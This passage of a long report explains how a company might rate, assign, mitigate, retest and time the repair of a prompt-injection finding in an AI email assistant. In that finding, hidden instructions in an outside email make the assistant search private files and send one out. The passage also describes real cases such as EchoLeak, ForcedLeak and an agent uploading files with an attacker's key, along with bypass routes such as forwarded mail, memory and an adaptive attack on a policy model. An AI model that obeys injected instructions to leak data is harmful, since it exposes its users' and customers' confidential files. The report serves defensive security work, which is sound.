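| N4 | Disruptive for more than one agency, or debilitating for one, such as a leak of most of its data |
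| N5 | Debilitating for more than one agency |

FedRAMP defines impact as the likely cumulative effect on all agencies that use the service. If the 1,000 employees in the earlier example worked at two agencies, the 300 documents could easily include contracts, personnel files and legal advice. That fits "large amounts or many types" of data at more than one agency, so Finding 14 would be N4. With only one agency as a customer, it would be N3. Judged only by the exercise, in which one document left one test account, it would be N2.

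N5 would require the loss of most of the data at more than one agency, which seems unlikely when each successful email yields one document from one employee's files. The provider has to be able to show that limit, because FedRAMP treats an unknown effect as debilitating until someone proves otherwise. To work out its deadline, the provider therefore rates Finding 14 as N4, likely exploitable and internet-reachable, assuming that at least two agencies use the assistant and that an attacker can repeat the attack across their staff. Under the same rules, providers with Class C or D certification should treat such a weakness as a reportable incident until they bring it down to N3 or below.

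FedRAMP lists eight factors for providers to consider, including how much of the service a weakness affects and how it interacts with other known weaknesses. Some prompts exploit Findings 14 and 16 together, so until the search engineers correct the permission check, Finding 14 is more dangerous than it appears from its own entry.

FedRAMP's method has gaps too. It gives no formula for likelihood and deliberately recommends no framework. The N-rating measures only the impact on federal agencies, so a leak that ruined a private customer could be rated low. A provider with other customers can ask the same questions about all its customers.

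### Why the ratings disagree

A decision table assigns an action without calculating a score. CERT/CC's *AIVSS*, an unfinished draft from a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, uses the state of exploitation, the agent's autonomy and the importance of what it can affect to assign a priority of defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle or immediate. OWASP intends its score and this kind of table to work together. Hidden text in email is a well-known method of attack, and the draft classes the assistant as a "specialist" because it acts on its own within a limited field. The repair is scheduled if a leak affects only one user's data, and out-of-cycle, meaning ahead of the normal schedule, if it affects a major business function.

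| Method | Rating of Finding 14 | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS base score | 7.1 (High) or 6.0 (Medium) | Whether the need for repeated attempts counts as an attack requirement |
| OWASP AIVSS | 8.4 (High) | An untested filter would lower it to Medium |
| Microsoft | Important | Automatic summaries would make it Critical |
| FedRAMP | N4, likely exploitable, internet-reachable | With one agency as a customer, it would be N3 |
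| CERT/CC draft | Out-of-cycle | If only one user's data were at risk, it would be scheduled |

Much of the disagreement is about which harm to measure. CVSS and Microsoft rate what one successful attack does, while FedRAMP adds up the likely harm to every agency. AIVSS raises the score based on what the agent could do in general. None of the five schemes uses the 30% success rate as a numerical input, although it can influence a judgement in some of them.

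For an AI product sold to many customers, FedRAMP's questions are the best basis for a deadline, because the provider has to consider repetition and scale to answer them. The provider can keep "High" in the register as a plain summary and record the N-rating beside it. Engineers can still use the recorded success rate to choose between two findings with the same rating and to check whether a change has helped.

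The exercise lead should also write down the assumptions behind the rating. Finding 14 would move from N3 to N4 as soon as a second agency signed a contract, even if the assistant and the attack stayed the same. The sales team would know about the contract before the engineers did, so someone has to tell the exercise lead.

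## Who owns the fix, and when can a finding be closed?

The register lists the engineering manager for the assistant's tools as the owner of Finding 14. The manager could reasonably object, because an outside supplier trained the model that followed instructions in a stranger's email, a colleague wrote the system prompt, and separate teams run document search and the mail servers. Each of them could also prevent at least some of the leaks.

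The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, describes the usual dispute when a chatbot leaks personal data. The model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its customer, and the application team blames the limits of the model. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the views of 272 specialists, and the consensus held model developers primarily responsible for security vulnerabilities. One anonymous participant called this "wrong-headed", arguing that the vulnerability is in the whole AI system and that no system can secure itself. Microsoft tells customers of its AI services that they remain accountable for mitigating prompt injection. Microsoft has a commercial interest in that position because it sells access to models, but the position fits Finding 14, where the supplier didn't decide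 that the assistant could search private files and send mail to strangers.

### Five places to fix one weakness

The speeds in this table are rough estimates for a company that rents its model.

| Layer | Typical fix for Finding 14 | Speed | Side effects | Team responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Train the model to ignore instructions in emails | Months | Other behaviour may change, so every product needs new tests | Model supplier |
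| System prompt | Tell the model to treat emails as data | Hours | The assistant may ignore harmless requests, and the wording may fail on the next model | Prompt author |
| Data and search | Remove hidden text from mail; keep sensitive files out of search | Days to weeks | Some genuine text disappears, and employees can't find some files | Data team |
| Tools and permissions | Require approval for outside mail; block private search while a stranger's text is present | Hours to switch a tool off, weeks to redesign it | More clicks, or a less useful assistant | Tools team |
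| Platform | Restrict where mail can go; check outgoing files | Days to weeks | The checks delay or block some legitimate mail | Platform team |

Editing the system prompt is the quickest fix but the least dependable. Pogorelec (2026), in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, reports that Amazon's cloud business and SANS regard prompt instructions as suggestions. In their view, the real control is "default-deny", where software refuses every action that nobody has explicitly allowed. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) shows why a good test result for a prompt can mislead. Added instructions cut an attack's success rate on GPT-4.1-mini from 100% to 1%. But an automated attacker that had never seen the wording of the model's strongest prompt defence needed at most 50 queries to find a version of the attack that got past it every time.

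Better training by the supplier helps but leaves a gap. Anthropic tested web-browsing agents by giving an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each test environment. The attack success rate was 13.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own and 8.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. Improved safeguards around the models lowered these rates to 1.9% and 1.4%, so in this test the safeguards made more difference than the choice of model. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), from a team at Google DeepMind, concludes that stronger models also help attackers by generating more complex injections, and advises against relying on model hardening alone.

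Conventional code outside the model has the best record so far. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences with more than 20,000 attacks from an attacker that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that succeeded was a filter in the application's code, which checked each answer before the user received it and leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. The researchers had planted those secrets. Filtering the email assistant's answers would be harder, because the filter would have to recognise any confidential document, even when paraphrased.

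Restrictions in code can also fail to stop a leak. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an agent that could reach only approved internet addresses, one of which was Anthropic's service. A malicious file contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key, and the agent used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The upload went through because its destination was on the approved list. If the email assistant could send email only to known business partners' domains, an attacker with a mailbox at one of those partners could still receive the document.

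### One owner, several teams

CoSAI's rule is that each component of an AI system should have exactly one accountable party. In its chatbot example, the model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting it. The platform provider is responsible for isolating customers from each other, the application developer for limiting which data the chatbot can reach, and the organisation that deploys it for classifying that data. Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) builds on a finer division of 247 control objectives across five roles. These lists help with writing contracts, but under such a scheme a finding that involves four components has four accountable parties, and the register can list only one.

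In most cases, a finding's owner is the manager whose team could stop the harm even if the model obeyed every hidden instruction. For Finding 14, that is the manager of the assistant's tools. If two teams qualify, the exercise lead chooses the one that can act sooner. If the teams still disagree after two working days, the risk owner decides. The other teams get linked tasks with their own deadlines, but the finding's owner is responsible for the whole repair. That owner also needs the authority to switch off the affected feature, because otherwise they would be responsible for a danger they couldn't control.

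Under the rule, neither a model nor an end user can own a finding. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), developers often delegate security to the model, through ambiguous prompts, or to end users who can't fully assess the risks.

A finding that depends on a supplier still needs an owner inside the company, and its deadline still applies. The owner reports the weakness, records the supplier's reference number, asks for an update every month and limits the harm in the meantime. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no reporting channel and only 18% explicitly addressed AI security. The company can make sure it has somewhere to send reports by putting a security contact and a response time in the contract. The contract should also state what happens if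 the supplier does nothing, because CoSAI's framework assigns responsibility but sets no penalty. When the supplier announces a more resistant model, the owner should run the retest before accepting that it fixes Finding 14.

The owner can usually apply a quick patch on the first day. *PI-Hunter* (2026), which describes an automated tool for finding injections, gives examples such as restricting a vulnerable interface, temporarily isolating a compromised source, or listing known malicious instructions in the system prompt. The paper says these aren't permanent defences, but they give the owner time for a proper repair, which may take longer than usual. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested how well 20 combinations of coding agent and model repaired 41 flaws triggered by a language model's own actions and 75 other flaws in related software. The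 41 were consistently harder and costlier to repair. The agents often failed to control what a model's output could do to the rest of the system, and Finding 14 needs that kind of control.

### Reduced, contained or removed

FedRAMP insists that mitigation and remediation are different things, and divides mitigation in two.

| FedRAMP's term | Meaning | Example for Finding 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Partially mitigated | An attack is less likely or less harmful than at first, but the risk of exploitation remains | An employee must approve every message to an outside address |
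| Fully mitigated | The likelihood or the harm is negligible, but tests still detect the weakness | Software blocks private search whenever a stranger's text is present, though the model still obeys hidden text |
| Remediated | The weakness is gone, and tests no longer detect it | The model never follows instructions in an email |

Nobody can supply the model in the last row. If the register allowed only "open" and "fixed", the owner would have to leave Finding 14 open for the life of the product or call it fixed after any improvement. FedRAMP's terms let the owner record progress accurately. Where a full solution isn't possible, FedRAMP tells providers to mitigate partially, and to do so "promptly, progressively, and persistently".

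FedRAMP calls a vulnerability remediated when it has gone and "is no longer detected". A scanner can check whether a faulty version of ordinary software is still installed, but a clean test of a language model is much weaker evidence that a vulnerability has gone. It is therefore sensible to close a finding only after remediation or full mitigation and a passed retest. A partially mitigated finding should stay open unless the risk owner accepts it.

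The owner of Finding 14 starts with the approval step, which goes live on 5 March. The assistant still tries to send the document in about 30% of attempts, but an employee now has to approve the message.

How much the approval step helps depends on how carefully people read the requests. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved roughly 93% of permission requests, and that they paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the provider can't tell from this figure how many malicious ones its customers would approve, and has to measure that itself. Suppose 50 staff from other departments each work through a morning's mail that includes one harmful request, and 10 of them approve it. An attack email that succeeds 30% of the time without the approval step would then succeed about 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of the time. An attacker who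 sends five emails to different employees would still have a 27% chance of getting a document, and 1,000 emails would leak about 60 documents. The approval step is worth having, but it is a partial mitigation, and with two agencies as customers the rating stays at N4.

### Accepting the remaining risk

The finding's owner plans a design change for June, so someone has to take responsibility for the risk between March and June. That should be the risk owner, never the finding's owner, who would be excusing their own delay. The risk owner also has a conflict of interest, because they manage a product the company wants to sell. For a finding rated N4 or N5, a second person who isn't responsible for the product's sales should also sign.

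| Field | Temporary acceptance for Finding 14 |
|---|---|
| Signed by | Risk owner and head of security, 12 March 2026 |
| Remaining risk | About 6% of attack emails could still leak a document |
| Reason | The design change needs work from three teams |
| Compensating controls | Outside mail is off by default for customers with especially sensitive files; each employee's assistant can send at most three outside attachments a day |
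| Expiry | 30 June 2026; if nobody renews the acceptance, the tools team switches off outside mail |
| Ends early if | The assistant gains another way to send data out; a new model tries to send the document clearly more often; a real attacker uses the method; another customer's data raises the severity |

A compensating control limits the danger while the weakness remains. It should work independently of the first mitigation. A second approval screen would be a poor choice, because an employee who clicks through one will probably click through the next. The daily limit is a better choice because it doesn't depend on anyone paying attention.

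The expiry date should have a consequence, or the acceptance will become permanent by default. The conditions that end an acceptance early matter just as much. For example, the release of a calendar tool that can invite outside guests would meet the first condition, and the lead would then re-evaluate the finding.

During this period the status in the register goes back to "assigned", because the owner still intends to fix the weakness. The status "accepted" is for weaknesses that nobody plans to fix. FedRAMP's definition is similar but adds a time limit. Its reporting rules require a provider to classify a vulnerability as accepted if it is not, or will not be, fully mitigated or remediated within 192 days of its evaluation. If the lead evaluated Finding 14 on 12 February, the 192 days would end on 23 August, and the approval step alone wouldn't pause the count.

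Customers would suffer from a leak, but they haven't signed the risk acceptance. FedRAMP partly addresses this by requiring providers to report each accepted vulnerability, with its rating and an explanation, to the agencies that use the service. It also suggests that agencies generally need to review these entries only when they first appear or when the agency's use of the service changes. An old acceptance could therefore go unread for years, which is another reason for the provider to set its own expiry date.

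### What a clean retest proves

On 15 June the design change goes live. Ordinary code marks every session that contains text from outside the customer's company. In a marked session, the assistant can't search private files. An employee who wants to answer a customer's question from company documents has to choose the files by hand.

The red team then repeats the original email. Suppose none of its n attempts succeeds. By the same formula as in the severity rating, the chance of that is (1 − p)^n for a true success rate of p. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

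p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 40 attempts all fail, the team can be 95% confident that the attack's success rate is below 7.2%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 attempts without a success, the smallest n for which 0.99^n is no more than 0.05. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same upper limit and is easier to remember.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest plausible success rate | Chance that 20 emails succeed at least once at that rate |
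|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 99.8% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 78% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 45% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 2% |

Forty failed attempts in a row show that the change has had an effect, but not that the attack has become rare. If the attack still worked 30% of the time, the chance of 40 straight failures would be less than one in a million. If it worked 0.1% of the time, a retest with 40 attempts would find nothing 96% of the time. Even a rate that low can matter when an attacker is persistent. On one public benchmark, Anthropic reports a success rate of roughly 0.1% for single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7, and 5% to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts.

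The team should choose the number of attempts beforehand. A weakness with a true rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing a 299-attempt retest by luck. If the owner may repeat the retest ten times without changing anything, the chance of at least one pass rises to 40%. If one attempt succeeds, the team can't dismiss it as a fluke. To show a rate below 1% with one success allowed, the team must have planned for 473 attempts.

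All of these figures assume independent attempts and cover only the attacks the team sampled, so another wording may work much better. If one wording in a thousand always succeeds, a team that tries 299 random wordings has a 74% chance of missing it, and an attacker who finds it can use it on every employee. Repeating the same attacks more often doesn't solve this, so the retest also needs different attacks and someone trying to break the fix.

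### Variants, an adaptive attacker and ordinary work

The red team starts testing variants with the 150 other prompts attached to Finding 14. It should report the results for each technique separately, because an owner who sees only the average might close a finding while some techniques still work. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) designed one patch, such as an authorisation check before a privileged action, for each of seven attack families and replayed the attacks from each family. The success rate fell by 36 percentage points on average, but the rate for attacks that used fictional framing or a false claim of trust was still about 33 points higher than for the rest.

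The adaptive attacker knows how the fix works and attacks its weakest part. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) is a good example of how to choose that target. Progent, the defence under test, limits an agent's tools with a policy outside the agent's model, but a second language model can update that policy during a task. The test's injection therefore presents the harmful action as a necessary step that someone has already authorised, to try to get the second model to allow it. Progent's developers had run their own adaptive attacks and reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%.

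The email assistant's new rule is ordinary code, so the attacker can't talk it round. The attacker can, however, try to get a stranger's text into a session without the mark. There are at least three ways to do this:

- An employee forwards the stranger's email to a colleague, so that it seems to come from inside the company.
- Somebody has saved a stranger's attachment to the shared drive, and document search retrieves it.
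- The text gets into the assistant's memory and returns in a later session. Finding 15 is about this weakness, so the fix for Finding 14 partly depends on the fix for Finding 15.

The June retest has four parts.

| Part | Amount | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Original email | 299 attempts, each in a fresh session | No document leaves |
| Variants | The 150 known prompts, ten attempts each | No document leaves, for any technique |
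| Adaptive attacker | Three days for a red teamer with full knowledge of the fix, plus an automated attacker | No document leaves by any route |
| Ordinary tasks | The same 200 tasks before and after the change | No clear fall in the number completed |

During the first three parts, a script approves every outgoing message so that the approval step can't hide a failure in the new design. The completion rate for ordinary tasks needs some tolerance, because chance alone can move a 95% rate by about three points either way over 200 tasks. A fall to 94% could therefore be chance, but a fall to 80% means the owner has fixed the leak by making the product so unreliable that people will stop using it or find ways around it.

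On 18 June the red teamer uses a forwarded email to get a document out, although the original email and all the variants had passed. The finding goes back to its owner, who changes the code to mark forwarded text as well. The data team helps by labelling saved attachments by source. The red team repeats all four parts, since the new change could have broken something that worked before. This time nothing gets out, and on 29 June the exercise lead closes Finding 14 as fully mitigated. The model still follows instructions in hidden text, so that danger stays in the risk register.

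### A test for every later change

Someone could undo the repair without noticing, for example by adding a search tool that ignores the mark. A regression test checks that an old failure hasn't returned. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists regression testing for safety among the field's open problems.

Most of the regression test for Finding 14 can be conventional. A short script opens a session that contains a stranger's text, requests a private file and checks that the software blocks the request. It does the same for forwarded mail, saved attachments and memory. These checks don't involve the model, so they give the same result every time and can run on every change in a few seconds. The test then runs the original email and a few variants through the whole product, ten times each, in case the parts work separately but fail together.

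An old attack can also stop working for reasons unrelated to the fix. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* reports that an attack on GPT-4.1-mini no longer worked in later measurements, when the model had also stopped carrying out the original instruction even with no defence added. The researchers couldn't identify the reason. With a more varied set of prompts, the model still issued a delete command in 41.4% of trials, so it hadn't become safe in general. A regression test that contained only the old attack would have passed every day without revealing this.

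The remedy is to run the same email against a test copy with the fix switched off, where about three attempts in ten should still succeed. If none does, the email has probably stopped working as an attack, and the red team needs to replace it. Only the exercise lead should be able to remove a test from the set, because an engineer facing a release deadline will be tempted to delete one that keeps failing.

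## What deadlines do organisations set, and do they meet them?

The register gave the owner of Finding 14 until 13 March 2026, 30 days after a tester confirmed the weakness. Whether the provider met that deadline depends on which event counts. The approval step went live on 5 March, eight days early, but the exercise lead did not close the finding until 29 June, 108 days late and 139 days after the red team found it. The deadline also arguably stopped applying on 12 March, when the risk owner and the head of security signed a temporary acceptance.

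A service-level agreement was originally a promise to a customer, often with compensation if the supplier broke it. Security teams also use the term for their own repair targets, which usually carry no penalty. In both cases, setting a single date for the whole job tends to lead to the argument above, so timing each stage separately works better.

### Five clocks

| Clock | Starts when | Stops when | May pause when |
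|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm | A report arrives or a test succeeds | A second tester repeats the attack, or records that it failed | The reporter hasn't answered a question that the tester needs answered |
| Evaluate | The tester confirms the finding | The register contains a rating and the reasoning | Never |
| Mitigate | The rating is in the register | A change that makes the attack rarer or less harmful is live, and a test shows that it works | Never |
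| Full fix | The rating is in the register | The owner puts the full fix live | The risk owner has signed an acceptance with an expiry date |
| Retest | The full fix goes live | The red team records a pass or a fail | The test copy of the product is out of service |

FedRAMP's older rules counted repair deadlines from the date of discovery and allowed 180 days for low-risk weaknesses. The new rules count from evaluation, so a provider that evaluates slowly gets extra time. To limit this, FedRAMP advises providers to evaluate every weakness within 14 days of detection for Class A, 7 for Class B, 5 for Class C and 2 for Class D. A Class D provider therefore has more time to evaluate a weakness of the worst kind (two days) than to act on it afterwards (12 hours).

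Pausing a repair deadline to wait for a supplier causes more trouble with AI than with ordinary software. Coalfire's *Managing Your Vulnerabilities, FedRAMP Style* explains that under the older FedRAMP rules, the time allowed for a repair that depended on an outside vendor began when the vendor released a fix, and the provider had to ask the vendor about progress every month. That is fair for a database with a patch on the way. For Finding 14, the equivalent release would be a model that never follows instructions in an email, so the repair period might never begin. A supplier's delay can justify extending the deadline for the full fix, but not the deadline for mitigation.

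When a fix fails its retest, the clock for the full fix should resume from where it stopped. Finding 14's design change went live on 15 June and failed its retest three days later. If a failed retest reset the clock, an owner could easily gain time by putting a weak fix live just before the deadline.

The SLA also has to specify whether deadlines run in calendar days or working days. CISA's directive for federal agencies uses calendar days, according to *CISA BOD 26-04*, a guide from the security contractor InfusionPoints. A three-day deadline that starts on a Friday therefore ends on Monday, so someone on the weekend shift needs permission to switch a feature off.

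Many SLAs don't specify what happens after a missed deadline. CISA's 2021 directive on known exploited flaws made agencies report their progress but didn't penalise the late ones, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. FedRAMP requires providers to report whether a weakness is overdue or likely to become so, and to explain why. A company can go further with little effort by setting its register to alert the owner's manager when three quarters of the repair time has passed, and the risk owner on the day after a missed deadline. If nobody signs an acceptance of the risk within two more days, the tools team can switch off the affected feature, and the prospect of this tends to make people find time for the repair.

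### CISA's deadlines for federal agencies

On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which combines and updates two earlier directives, BOD 19-02 and BOD 22-01. It is compulsory for civilian federal agencies, which must start meeting its deadlines by 7 December 2026. The deadline for a flaw depends on four yes-or-no questions:

- Is the flaw in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have already used?
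- Can untrusted people reach the affected system over a public network?
- Can attackers reliably automate the attack, from finding a target to exploiting it?
- Does the attack give total control of the software (or all the information on the system), or only partial control?

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all sixteen combinations, which fit into eight rows.

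| Known exploited | Publicly exposed | Automatable | Deadline, partial control | Deadline, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Next system upgrade | Next system upgrade |
| No | No | Yes | 60 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | No | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | No | 14 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Yes | 14 days | 3 days, with forensic triage |
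| Yes | Yes | No | 14 days | 3 days, with forensic triage |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 days | 3 days, with forensic triage |

Forensic triage means checking whether an attacker has already got in. A flaw that meets two of the criteria can have a deadline of 14 days or 60, depending on which two it meets. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* describes the deadline as depending on how many criteria a flaw meets, which is roughly right.

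The deadline can change with the circumstances. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that an agency may get more time if it takes a system off the internet. A new entry in the catalogue can immediately cut the deadline from 60 days to 14.

CISA is trying to reduce work as well as speed up repairs. At one large agency it analysed, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA and now works for the security company runZero, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and said he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. Recent figures support his doubt. CISA officials quoted by CyberScoop cited Verizon's annual breach report, which found that organisations had fully fixed 26% of the catalogue's flaws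 in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time was 43 days, while the longest deadline for any flaw in the catalogue is now 14 days. However, Verizon's figures cover organisations in general, and federal agencies may do better.

### How far the directive reaches AI flaws

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) identifies known exploited flaws by CVE number. For every numbered flaw, CISA publishes answers to three of the four questions, so each agency has to judge only whether its own system is exposed. This works well for an AI tool that an agency installs itself, if the tool's flaws have CVE numbers.

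Finding 14 has no number, so CISA publishes no answers for it and it can't appear in the catalogue. An agency could still answer the questions itself. Nobody is known to have used the attack, any stranger can send the assistant an email, and a script can send thousands. The attacker gets some documents but no general control, so the impact is partial and the deadline would be 14 days. (The definition of "partial" also includes attacks with a small chance of total control, a rare case of an official scheme making room for an attack that only works sometimes.)

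The agency would then have 14 days to install an update that doesn't exist, and only the provider can change the assistant's code. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) that CISA's guidance doesn't address flaws without a patch. The firm also calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and warns that companies may mistake them for a schedule everyone should follow. The directive affects hosted AI products mainly through contracts and FedRAMP.

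### FedRAMP's repair windows

FedRAMP's definition of a vulnerability covers any feature of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help someone defeat the system's protections. It doesn't require a CVE number, so Finding 14 counts.

Six days after the directive, FedRAMP (2026) brought forward the deadline for its own rules to match it. Cloud providers must comply by 7 December 2026, with a grace period to 7 March 2027. The earlier plan gave them until June 2027, with grace to January 2028. During the grace period, a provider that isn't ready can keep its certification under a corrective action plan, which FedRAMP will announce to all agencies. After that, FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any service that doesn't follow the rules.

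The repair windows inside these mandatory rules are phrased as "should". For a Class C provider, they run from the date of evaluation:

| N-rating | Likely exploitable, internet-reachable | Likely exploitable, not internet-reachable | Not likely exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 2 days | 4 days | 16 days |
| N4 | 4 days | 8 days | 64 days |
| N3 | 16 days | 32 days | 128 days |
| N2 | 48 days | 128 days | 192 days |

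The window for an exploitable, reachable N4 weakness is 8 days in Classes A and B and 2 days in Class D. These deadlines are worded as "should", but FedRAMP tells providers in its help pages to address every "should" in their security records, either by showing how they follow it or by explaining why they don't yet and what risk that leaves for customers. A provider that misses one deadline has to explain the overdue item, but is far from losing its certification.

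These windows are much shorter than most repair deadlines because the provider doesn't have to finish the repair in time. FedRAMP asks a Class C provider to lower the weakness's N-rating within the window, by mitigation or remediation. But providers should fix known exploited flaws by CISA's date, even if they have already fully mitigated them.

FedRAMP says it has confirmed with CISA that providers who follow its rules will meet or exceed the directive's expectations, but the two tables of deadlines don't match row by row. The directive allows 14 days for an exposed, automatable flaw that gives partial control, while FedRAMP would allow a Class C provider 48 days if the likely harm to agencies was narrow. A provider with a numbered flaw of this kind would be wise to use the shorter period.

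### Finding 14 by FedRAMP's clock

If the rules had already applied in February and the provider had held a Class C certification, it would have had four days to lower the rating of Finding 14. The exercise lead evaluated the finding on 12 February and rated it N4, exploitable and internet-reachable, so the deadline would have been 16 February.

The approval step went live on 5 March, 17 days late, and the rating stayed at N4. The provider's 30-day target for a "High" finding was far too long for a government cloud service.

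A quicker owner could have switched off outside mail on day 7 for one of the two agencies that use the assistant. A leak could then have disrupted only one agency, so the rating would have dropped to N3, which has a 16-day window. The next reduction would be due on day 23 (4 March) if a new rating starts a new window, or on day 19 (28 February) if the count still runs from the original evaluation.

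FedRAMP's wording allows both readings. The windows run "from evaluation" and depend on the "current" rating, which could mean a longer window counted from the same start. But providers must also report the time of each "completed and evaluated reduction", which suggests that every reduction gets its own evaluation. The provider should plan for day 19 until FedRAMP settles the question. The second step could be as simple as switching off outside mail for the other agency too.

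Knox, which runs cloud environments for federal agencies, has published how it handles choices like this. It uses the earliest of the date from FedRAMP's table, CISA's date if the flaw is in the catalogue, and its own 72-hour limit for threats that its security tools have validated. Because several agencies share its environments, it also raises N3 findings to N4. Under those rules, Finding 14 would have a deadline of four days at most, and dropping one agency wouldn't extend the deadline.

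### What companies achieve

The best available data on repair times come from a company that sells testing. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) analyses more than 16,500 penetration tests by Cobalt at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years, together with a survey of 450 security leaders and practitioners. (Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, the press release, puts the number of organisations at more than 2,700.)

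Testers rated 32% of their findings in AI and language model applications as high risk, compared with 12% across all tests. Organisations had resolved 38% of those high-risk AI findings, up from 21% a year earlier but the lowest rate for any type of test. The typical organisation resolves 86% of its high-risk findings of all kinds.

The gap between 38% and 86% probably overstates the difference. The first figure is for a type of test and the second is for a typical organisation, so a few organisations with many neglected findings would affect them differently. AI tests are also likely to be newer on average, which leaves less time to fix the findings. But neither point easily explains why AI came last among all the test types.

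Gunter Ollman, Cobalt's chief technology officer, blames the unrepaired findings on flaws inside the models, which security staff often can't fix directly. Finding 14 partly supports this. Its owner couldn't repair the model but did cut off the assistant's access to private files. If other companies are leaving AI findings open while they wait for a better model, some of the unrepaired 62% may be easier to deal with than they seem. Ollman similarly advises companies to block a model's access to data instead of waiting for the vendor. He also recommends continuous testing, which Cobalt sells.

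Speed varies even more than the resolution rate. The half-life of a set of findings is the time it takes to resolve half of them. For high-risk findings it is 10 days at the top-performing organisations and 249 days at the slowest tenth. If findings close at a constant rate, the share still open after t days with a half-life of h days is:

share open = 0.5^(t/h)

| Half-life | Open after 4 days | After 30 days | After 90 days | After 192 days |
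|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 76% | 12.5% | 0.2% | Almost none |
| 30 days | 91% | 50% | 12.5% | 1% |
| 249 days | 99% | 92% | 78% | 59% |

Even the top performers in Cobalt's data would miss a 30-day deadline for one finding in eight. A company that promises to close 90% of its high-risk findings within 30 days needs a half-life of about nine days, slightly better than the best in that data. Organisations should probably do this calculation before copying a 30-day target from a template. FedRAMP's four-day window is realistic only because organisations can meet it with a partial measure, without fully closing the finding.

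The constant rate is a simplification. Engineers usually fix the easy findings first, so the curve flattens as mostly hard ones remain. The formula may not work at all for high-risk AI findings, because a group with only 38% of findings closed hasn't reached its half-life.

Organisations with continuous testing programmes were 4.5 times as likely to resolve critical findings within three days as those that test for compliance or only occasionally. This correlation doesn't show that continuous testing causes faster repairs. A company with enough money and staff to test all year can also afford engineers to do the repairs, and it might fix things just as quickly with one test a year. Cyentia Institute does rule out a higher share of high-risk findings as the reason some organisations are slower, since fast and slow organisations start with about the same share.

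In the survey, 57% of top executives said that their organisation consistently meets its remediation SLAs, but only 15% of practitioners agreed. Some of the executives may be badly informed. Others may be defining "on time" differently, as the three accounts of Finding 14 suggest. An executive who sees "mitigated on 5 March" on a dashboard can reasonably count the finding as on time, while the engineer who was still rewriting the session code in June can reasonably count it as late. Anyone reporting SLA performance should therefore give a separate figure for each way of timing a repair.

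### How long some known AI flaws took

Public cases with both a report date and a fix date are useful because they involve products people were using at the time. Three such cases from 2025 resemble Finding 14 to different degrees.

| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), in Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025 | About four months |
| ForcedLeak, in Salesforce's Agentforce | 28 July 2025 | 8 September 2025 | 42 days |
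| CurXecute (CVE-2025-54135), in the coding tool Cursor | 7 July 2025 | 29 July 2025 | 22 days |

EchoLeak is almost the same attack. Researchers at Aim Security found that a stranger's email could make Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, leak internal data without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before publishing the CVE number in June, so customers had nothing to install. BOD 26-04's deadline would have had no effect, because an agency following the directive would have learnt about the flaw after it was fixed.

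In ForcedLeak, found by Noma Security, the attacker put hidden instructions into a web form for sales enquiries. The stolen data went to a domain on Salesforce's list of trusted sites. The domain's registration had expired, so the researchers could buy it for a few dollars. Salesforce fixed this by enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents. Like the best fixes for Finding 14, this change is outside the model.

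Cursor's developers added a fix for the CurXecute vulnerability to their code one day after Aim Security reported it on 7 July, but users couldn't get the repaired version until 29 July, 22 days after the report. Anyone who was slow to update went without the fix for longer. An SLA should therefore count a full fix as complete only when the change is live for customers.

In all three cases, good engineers at large companies needed weeks or months to fix this type of weakness, and would have missed a four-day deadline for a complete repair. Three cases are too few to give a reliable average, and they leave out the flaws that vendors never fixed or never discussed.

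### When findings arrive faster than repairs

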